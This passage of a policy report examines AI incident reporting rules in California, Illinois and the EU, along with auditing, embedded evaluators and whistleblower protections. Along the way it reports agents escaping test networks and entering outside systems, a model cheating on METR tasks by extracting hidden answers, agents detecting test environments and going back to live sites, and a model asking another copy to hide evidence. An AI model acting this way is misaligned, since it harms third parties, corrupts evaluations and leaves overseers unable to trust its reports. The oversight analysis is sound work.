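These time savings are also hypothetical. California's deadline didn't apply because nobody was injured, and the New York and Illinois laws have the same injury requirement. Moran's bill does list attempts by a model to gain unauthorised access to systems, but the reports would go to the US Commerce Department, which would have to decide whether to tell Australia. Australia is now considering its own reporting deadline.

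The false tip to the Philadelphia police follows a similar pattern. According to Hoefer, police criticised the roughly two months it took to detect and report the tip. Detection took at least seven weeks, while recognition and filing together took less than three weeks. A 72-hour deadline might have saved a week or two, and a 15-day deadline would probably have saved very little.

Anthropic publicly disclosed the visa form submissions in October, at least four months after the first batch in May and at least one month after the second in August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and the State Department said its systems had not been compromised and that it had processed none of the forms. The harm was slight, but if Anthropic had noticed the May submissions by July, it could have blocked the live website before its model returned to it in August. A reporting deadline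 that runs from discovery would have prevented the second batch only if Anthropic had already known about the first.

The earliest of Anthropic's test break-ins happened between 91 and 120 days before the company disclosed them on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests had been misconfigured. Google confirmed its May incident in September, between three and five months later. These dates show only the total delay between each incident and its public disclosure. The five-day and seven-day rules best suit break-ins. Either would have required an earlier report to a government if the company had known about the incident for longer than the deadline before disclosing it, but neither would have required earlier disclosure to the public.

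### Victims, governments and the public

The three audiences need different information at different speeds. The victim should usually hear first. Services Australia could have changed passwords, saved its access records and checked what the agent had read, but OpenAI did not notify it for 84 days. Logs showing what the agent read may no longer exist after three months.

A developer can also avoid much of the recognition delay when notifying a victim, because it only has to know that its agent got into somebody else's computer. It can establish that long before its lawyers decide whether the event is a "critical safety incident". The reporting sections of the three state laws require developers to report to state offices and, in emergencies, to another suitable authority, but not to the victim. The EU's data protection rules require the organisation responsible for the data to tell people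 when a breach puts them at high risk, but that organisation can't warn anyone about a break-in it hasn't noticed.

Governments need notice soon afterwards, because they may have to look for other victims or warn other developers. The public can usually wait longer, and even the securities rule lets the US Attorney General delay a public filing for reasons of national security or public safety. A law should set separate deadlines for telling the victim and telling the public, so that a company can't use a public delay as an excuse to keep the victim waiting.

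### Shortening the time to detection

If the reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an event, a company that monitors its agents closely has to report earlier than one that doesn't. A company that barely looks at its logs can take three months to notice the same event and still file on time. A shorter deadline makes this worse because it puts more pressure on the company that monitors closely.

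Signatories to the EU Code commit to looking for incidents in outside sources such as media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to telling users and other third parties how to report problems. California, New York and Illinois let members of the public report incidents to the state. These channels can reveal events that a developer missed, but only if someone outside notices them and suspects an AI model. If an agent quietly reads a few files, the only sign the victim sees may be one strange login.

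Under the Code, developers should also keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs, because by the time they become aware of one, the records may be scattered, lost or overwritten.

A more direct approach would be to require developers to review their agents' outside connections within a fixed period after each test or task. With a seven-day limit for the review and a 72-hour deadline for reporting, Australia could have heard about the June 18 access by June 28, 74 days earlier than it did. The developer would still have had to find that connection among a great many harmless ones, and a large developer would need software to do most of the searching. An agent might also disguise what it did.

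Reviewing all agents' connections within a week would be very expensive, so the law could start with the riskiest cases, such as tests of hacking ability and agents that can log into other people's systems. An inspector could check compliance by comparing test dates with review dates, which is much easier than deciding months later when a company counts as having discovered something.

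## What makes a report accurate and complete

A report that arrives within days does little good if officials can't rely on it. A report is reliable when its facts are right, it leaves out nothing that could change the reader's decision, another expert could check its claims, and it makes clear how sure the developer is of them.

A report can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose the developer in the payroll case reports that its agent read three files. That may be true, but the report is incomplete if the agent also copied a list of passwords. If the developer has deleted its logs, nobody can check the number. If the logs cover only half of the agent's visit, the developer should report only that the agent read at least three files.

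### Honest mistakes and false statements

Companies will get some things wrong in their reports, especially in the first few days after an incident. An engineer may misread a log, or blame a break-in on a stolen laptop because that was the cause of the last three. Misreporting is deliberate when someone at the company knows that a statement is false, or leaves out a fact in order to mislead. A law should make honest mistakes easy to correct, because a company that expects punishment for every error will report as little as it can.

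California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer's engineer sincerely blamed a laptop for an incident after only glancing at the logs, the exemption might not apply, because a careful engineer would have looked further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exemption among the changes legislators made to address opposition. The exemption is sensible, and the ban's narrow scope is a bigger weakness. The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and, for large developers, compliance with their own safety frameworks, so a lie about how many payroll files an AI agent read might not break it.

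Omissions are harder to judge than false statements, since an official can't easily tell whether a company hid a fact or hadn't found it yet. Specific questions on a form help, because the company has to answer them, leave them blank or admit that it doesn't know.

### One incident on two forms

California's form has four items and the EU Code of Practice has nine. The European Commission turned the Code's list into a reporting template on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

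Suppose an agent gets out of a test network, logs into a hospital's computers and changes the settings of a drug pump, and a patient receives an overdose. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so California's law covers it. Suppose the EU Code applies too. The California report could read:

1. Date: March 3.
2. Why the incident qualifies: loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury.
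3. Description: During a test, an AI agent gained access to a hospital's computers and changed the settings of a drug pump. One patient received an overdose and has recovered.
4. Internal use: yes.

The final report under the EU Code could read:

1. Dates: March 3, from 02:10 to 02:52.
2. Harm and victim: One patient received twice the prescribed dose of morphine for 40 minutes, spent two days in intensive care and recovered.
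3. Chain of events: We told the agent to break into a practice server. A badly configured gateway let it reach the internet, where it found the hospital's maintenance password in a public code repository. It logged in and changed one pump's settings.
4. Model: an unreleased model, in the version of February 20, with most of its refusals switched off for the test.
5. Evidence: the agent's action log, the gateway's log and the hospital's access records. The agent's log has a gap of 11 minutes.
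6. Response: We stopped all tests on the network, told the hospital, and saved copies of the model and the test network.
7. Recommendations: Warn the network supplier's other customers, and tell hospitals with this pump to change the maintenance password.
8. Root cause: Our instructions listed no permitted addresses, and the agent treated every machine it could reach as part of the exercise. The supplier had changed the gateway's settings on February 27, and nobody tested them again.
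9. Related patterns: Agents tried to get through the gateway in 14 of our previous 60 tests and failed each time.

Both reports are true, but an official who has only the California version can do little except ask for more information. She doesn't know that other hospitals may have the same weak password, or that other developers rent the same kind of network. The root cause and the earlier attempts would help another developer most. It could retest its gateway after every change and give its agents a list of permitted addresses. Even if those two came only in the final report, the official would have the recommendations within days.

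California's form is a minimum, so a company could include all of this in its description, though the law calls for a "short and plain statement". The form also has two questions that the EU list lacks. One requires the developer to explain why the event qualifies, which commits it to an interpretation of the law. The other is about internal use, and officials can learn from the answer whether the public was exposed to the model.

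The visa applications filed by Anthropic's model show why the chain of events matters. According to Hoefer, the practice form failed to load, and the model then found the real one. Another developer that reads this can check what its own agents do when a practice page breaks. It would learn much less from knowing only that a model had submitted 20 applications.

The EU list also leaves out the date when the developer found out about the incident, though it includes the dates of the incident itself. The form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised it had to report it. It also has a box for marking the report as initial, follow-up or final, which act legal found missing from the general-purpose template. The Commission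 could copy both the date boxes and the report-status box.

Reporting forms should also be similar. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare produced data that analysts couldn't compare, and it recommends a standard set of information that can be partly adapted to each field. For near misses involving agents, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. Recording the assignment is useful because nobody can tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions without knowing what they were.

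### The records behind a report

Under the Code, a developer describes its evidence but doesn't have to attach it. An official who doubts the report has to ask for the records and can check them only if the developer kept them.

The most important record of an incident involving an agent is a log of the instructions the agent received, what it read, the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote. Investigators also need to know which version of the model was running and which safeguards were on. If the incident happened during a test, they also need the test settings, such as the tools the agent had and the network addresses it could reach.

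What the agent read can determine whether an event counts as a control incident under the US government's October 2026 guidance. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition requires an "uninstructed" action, meaning one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. If the agent obeyed a command that an attacker hid on a web page, the action counts as instructed. Two logs with identical commands can therefore record different kinds of incident, and a reader would need the text of the page to tell which one occurred.

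According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the same guidance advises developers to preserve the model's weights and the environment in which it ran, as far as an investigation needs them. Investigators can then run the same model in the same environment and see whether it does the same thing. They would have to repeat this many times, because a model's choices vary by chance. If the model was still in training, the developer must save the version involved in the incident, since further training changes the model.

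An investigation can fail even with plenty of logs if their quality is poor. A CISA guide warns about logs that arrive late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or are kept only as summaries, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). The guide also treats the output of AI tools as derived data rather than an authoritative record. A developer that uses a model to search millions of log entries should therefore check the original entries before reporting the model's findings.

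Rules on how long to keep records vary a great deal:

| Rule | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Information gathered for incident reporting | At least five years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later |
| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| US federal agencies, 2021 memo | Priority security logs | 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage |
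| US federal agencies, May 2026 memo | Security logs | Six months searchable and 12 months retrievable |

The federal retention periods come from Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. The government lengthened them in 2021 because several agencies had lacked the logs to investigate attacks such as SolarWinds, in which hackers broke into agencies through a supplier's software. It shortened them this year because most agencies couldn't afford or manage to keep so much data without a clear use for it, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026).

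The EU's five-year retention period applies only to information that a developer has gathered about incidents. The Code's incident rules set no minimum period for keeping raw logs. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI learned of its agent's access at least 44 days after it happened. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs of that access when it learned of it.

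GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The cost of storing it depends on the type of record. In the earlier example of a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day, a brief log entry of 5 kilobytes per action would total about 18 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. If the company also kept everything the agent had in view, at 500 kilobytes per action, the total would be about 1,800 terabytes a year. A rule could require companies to keep brief entries for several years and full records for perhaps six months, with a longer period for tests of dangerous abilities.

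Regulators would have few technical standards to use. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, including records of a model's life cycle and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Mondaq notes that NIST's guide to managing logs has had no meaningful update in two decades.

### Working out which agent acted

Attribution was fairly simple in the payroll case because one agent left one login. It would be harder if the developer ran 300 copies of the same model at once and all of them reached the internet through one gateway. The payroll company's records would show the gateway's address and a time, such as 02:14. If the gateway's clock could be off by two minutes and 40 agents used the gateway around then, the developer would have 40 candidates with identical weights.

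Agents can also divide the work. Agent A finds the password and posts it where the others can read it. Agent B logs in, then starts agent C to read the files. A report that blamed only agent C would be accurate but incomplete, and it might lead the company to fix the wrong thing. The EU list includes "the model involved", which fits badly if A and C run on different models.

Sometimes an incident arises from the interaction between AI agents, and no single agent is at fault. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes each incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. A useful report on such a case would have to describe how the systems interacted,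 but there may be no single developer who has all the logs.

Victims face a harder problem because they see only the intruder's side of the connection. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The public did not learn which models were responsible until five days later, when OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had carried out the attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

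GovAI recommends that the law require more reliable attribution. A developer could do much of this by giving each agent its own identifier and login, recording which other agent started it, and logging every outside connection at a gateway. An investigator would match the victim's access record to a connection in the gateway's log, use the identifier to find the agent's own log, and find the model version there.

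The agents must not be able to alter these logs. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Identifiers also fail if one agent steals another's login. So a developer should report how it made the attribution and how confident it is, especially in the first few days.

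### Why a test result needs its method

Scheduled reports depend more on test results than on logs, and a test result can change greatly with the way testers count. In June 2026, for example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model can run, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

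The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
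|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — |

A model's reported success rate depends on how cheating is counted. For example, if a model solves three of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails four, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (three of seven) if the tasks it cheated on are left out. The effect on METR's estimate was larger because the test has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

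METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion may well be right, but readers should know that it rests on this evidence and not on the time horizon.

None of the treatments is correct for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how much work the model can do without cheating. But a model that can extract hidden code has shown a skill that matters for security, and scoring the attempt as zero hides that skill. A company that published only one number from the test could choose 11.3 hours to reassure a regulator or 270 hours to impress investors. It should publish all three results, along with how often the model cheated.

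The EU Code has a good standard for evaluations that reports could follow, covering internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself, which requires enough runs and a close look at what the model did in them. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The European Commission lists ways to demonstrate each, including documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

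Those differences can change what a number means. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Eurasia Review warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

The figure of 122 matters as much as the 10. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that a count of failures means little without the number of opportunities for failure. If reported incidents double in a year, the models may be worse, the monitoring may be better, or people may be using the models twice as much. Developers know how many tasks their agents perform, so they could easily include this number in their reports.

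### When models recognise a test

A careful test can still mislead if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs found its agents probing Epoch AI's live website and redirected them to a local copy, but the agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the live site twice.

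These cases show that models can recognise artificial surroundings, but not that the models behaved better because of it, and Trajectory's agents clearly didn't. Good results are still harder to interpret, because a model might behave better when it recognises such surroundings. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. It wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

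A developer should report whether it looked for signs that the model recognised that it was being tested, how often it found them, and whether the model behaved differently in those runs. Suppose a model's written reasoning mentions being tested in 60 of 200 runs, and the model breaks a rule in 1 of those 60 runs and in 14 of the other 140. The overall rate is 7.5%, but the rate in runs that don't mention a test is 10%, which is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Even 10% may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

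The developer should also disclose whether it trained the model's written reasoning, for example by penalising suspicious thoughts. Such training can teach a model to hide its intentions, so without this disclosure readers can't tell how much innocent-looking reasoning should reassure them. METR counted OpenAI's decision not to train this way as a good safety practice.

### Corrections and redactions

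Developers will have to correct some reports, and corrections are most useful when they are easy to see. If a company replaces "a stolen laptop" with "an agent" in a ten-page document, an official who read the first version may never notice. The company should state what it changed, when and why, and keep the earlier version. The EU Code requires developers to list changes this way when they update a safety framework, but not when they update an incident report. California's law doesn't specify what an amended incident report must contain.

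A record of earlier versions also helps separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones. If the company blamed a laptop on Monday, found the agent's login on Wednesday and corrected the report on Thursday, the mistake was probably honest. If it had already found the login the Friday before, it would need to explain why it blamed the laptop.

Readers need to know when information has been redacted from a report. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

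A transparency report could state that testers got past the biology filter and that the company left out the method to protect public safety. Readers would learn that the filter had failed without learning how to defeat it. If the company deleted the whole passage without a note, readers might assume that the filter had worked. Trade secrecy is the easiest reason for withholding information to abuse, because a company could try to call an embarrassing test result a trade secret.

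California's redaction rule covers published documents such as transparency reports and safety frameworks, not the confidential incident reports that developers send to the state. It doesn't specify when the five years for keeping unredacted text begin, and it doesn't give officials a routine right to read what a company removed. The EU Code lets developers redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires, so a company can't leave out the root cause just because it wants to keep it secret.

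Some reasons for secrecy are temporary. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on an online forum, argues that secrecy should rest on a specific risk and be open to later review. A description of an unpatched flaw could help an attacker, but it is much less dangerous once everyone has installed the patch. California could require developers to review their redactions every year and restore any text that no longer needs protection.

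## How reports are checked from outside

Developers choose which logs to read and which tests to run, so they also determine what they will have to report. Suppose two developers each run 10,000 agent tests in a year. One reviews every outside connection and finds that no agent left the test network, while the other reviews none. Neither files an incident report, so a California state official can't tell which developer checked.

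Outside checks have to catch both false reports and missing ones, which require different methods. Investigators can catch a false report by comparing it with the records. If a developer claims that its agent read three payroll files, an investigator with the agent's log and the payroll company's access records can probably confirm or refute the claim in an afternoon. To discover that a report is missing, somebody has to learn of the event another way, by searching records that nobody has flagged or by hearing from an employee or a victim.

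These checks are still needed when the law requires companies to report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies may comply only superficially unless they also have reasons to want to report.

### Penalties for false or missing reports

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. So to win a case, the state would probably need to obtain internal messages and test records showing what the company's staff knew at the time.

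Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, leaves out a required document or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the state can fine, which has revenue just above $500 million.

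Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that anyone will discover an incident it has kept quiet. The expected penalty for one violation is then at most $100,000, or $1 million under the earlier version. Either amount would do little to deter a company that might lose a $5 million contract by reporting the incident. Bad publicity and lawsuits are further deterrents, but they also depend on somebody finding out.

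The EU's fines are much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million. The Commission can fine companies for negligent as well as deliberate breaches, and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

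But fines alone don't uncover violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without strong third-party verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Lawsuits can help a little, because courts can order companies to hand over records. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). But that case is about responsibility for the attacks, not false or missing reports.

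### Independent investigation of serious events

GovAI proposes that the law require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Outsiders now investigate only if the developer agrees, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation either.

Investigators need much more than the report and the logs the company selects. METR proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In the payroll case, investigators could learn from the network logs how the agent got out, but they might need the training records to learn that the developer had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any available route.

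A law would also have to specify who decides whether an event is serious enough to investigate. If the developer decides, it can avoid an investigation by describing a break-in as minor. A safer rule would make some investigations automatic, such as when an agent gets into another organisation's computers, and let a public agency order others.

An investigation can correct a false report, but it can't start until somebody outside the company knows about the incident. It also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings, so GovAI wants developers to plan how to fix the failures and regulators to check that they carry out those plans. California is poorly placed to do this because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds, the state's emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour.

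### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

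Illinois will require developers to give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public will see much less. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

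The main weakness of a compliance audit is that it measures a developer against its own safety framework, so a developer that promised little testing can do little testing and pass.

Audits are a poor way to find rare events. Suppose a developer's agents carried out a million test runs last year and broke out of the test network in five of them. An auditor who reads 1,000 runs at random has about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and would have to read about 130,000 to have a 50% chance. Auditors would do better to start with the riskiest tests and examine how the developer searches for break-outs. They could also plant a few fake break-outs to see whether the developer's monitoring finds them.

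*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive reliance on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. It also recommends that auditors examine risks across the whole company. A yearly compliance check falls well short of the top level, but Illinois does give auditors access to non-public information.

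### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate auditors instead of developers. Neither law requires companies to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though an audit can help reduce their liability for harm.

From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering with the state under AB 1405. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign someone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company in the previous 12 months.

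SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" that the state credentials. A buyer can use the registry to see who the auditors are and what standards they claim to follow, but the higher tier should give better evidence of their competence.

These rules cover audits that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Testing whether a model can find flaws in hospital software probably doesn't count, so the rules may exclude some of the most useful outside work on frontier models.

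On September 18, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up both laws and convened experts to recommend further changes. He asked them to consider having verification organisations work inside the companies to check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

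Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and internal use, so in principle they are better placed than yearly auditors to find problems that nobody has reported.

OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale in the summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to review the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

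Anthropic then gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal:

| Arrangement | Staff and access | What the evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | One researcher each, accompanied on site; internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
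| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six researchers with company laptops and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Their own assessments. Anthropic can't block them but can ask to remove narrow categories such as customer data, and METR can explain and criticise the removals |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

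Before these terms were settled, the companies and evaluators argued over who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, because evaluators may later work for a rival, but readers may need some of the same details to judge a model's risk.

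The agreement with METR is also unusual for Anthropic, because METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes OpenAI's new agreements as useful but short of Altman's pledge. Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, but OpenAI gives them access based on what each evaluation needs. The difference matters most for detecting missing reports, because evaluators can't ask for a record they don't know exists.

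Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but if the logs are gone, an employee's memory may be the only evidence that an incident happened. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Another limit is the number of people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He is right that six people will miss things, but they will still find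 more than someone who visits once a year, provided they can choose where to look. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could decide not to renew it after a bad report.

### When developers choose and pay their auditors

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Even if Faculty does excellent work, an outsider can't tell whether it wrote a mild report because the model is safe or because it wanted to keep Anthropic's business.

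Nonprofits face this pressure too. Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the labs so the labs will want to work with them again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators and asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, who compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted.

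Illinois addresses part of this problem by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Morrison Foerster notes that payment also can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a more lenient one the following year.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Newsom's experts, who reported on November 18, suggest that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself. They also want it to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who aren't independent or competent enough. Assignment and pooled payment would work best together. Companies could use fee negotiations to put pressure on auditors the state had assigned, and auditors known to be tough would get little work if a fund paid them but companies still chose them.

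Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a good reason to keep voluntary embedded evaluators alongside compulsory audits, but a company that does the minimum when the law requires an audit might well do nothing if it didn't.

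Even the state would struggle to find people with no ties to the industry. Of the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's law, which Ziosi co-wrote, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the state emergency office that receives incident reports. AB 1405 restricts people who move from a developer to an auditor, but the rules described here don't mention auditors who hope to work for a developer next.

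### Employees who come forward

An employee may know that a report is false or missing without special access. SB 53 widened the protection for employees who come forward. California's general whistleblower law already lets any employee report a legal violation to the government, and SB 53 created new violations to report, such as making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to report a critical safety incident.

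SB 53 also protects a smaller group of "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and inform the board every quarter. The law doesn't stop a company from trying to identify that person, which may be easy if few people can use the channel. Illinois has a similar system and also lets covered employees use its attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

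The biggest loss in the final version of SB 53 was whistleblower protection for contractors, which a July 2025 version included but legislators removed before the bill passed. Developers often use contractors to attack their models and test their safety, so the change excludes people who are likely to notice problems. A few contractors may still qualify. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to the state's expansive definitions of "employee", and the Institute for Law & AI thinks full-time contractors on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees.

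Critics call the protection too narrow in other ways. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard, before or after harm occurs. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, complained that an AI whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. But an engineer who can't tell whether a fault could kill more than 50 people may well decide to keep quiet.

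Suppose an engineer at the AI company in the payroll case wants to tell the Attorney General about the break-in. Nobody was hurt, so the company had no duty to report it under SB 53, and the break-in involved only a few files, which fell far short of a catastrophic risk. She would be protected only if she reasonably believed that the break-in violated some other law, such as one against hacking.

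Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied to the critics that protecting too many people would lead more people to misuse the protection. He said Encode had tried to balance public safety against companies' fears about trade secrets and bad publicity. This is a fair argument against protecting employees who publish secret documents online, but a much weaker one against protecting contractors who report to the Attorney General, because California exempts whistleblower reports to that office from public-records requests.

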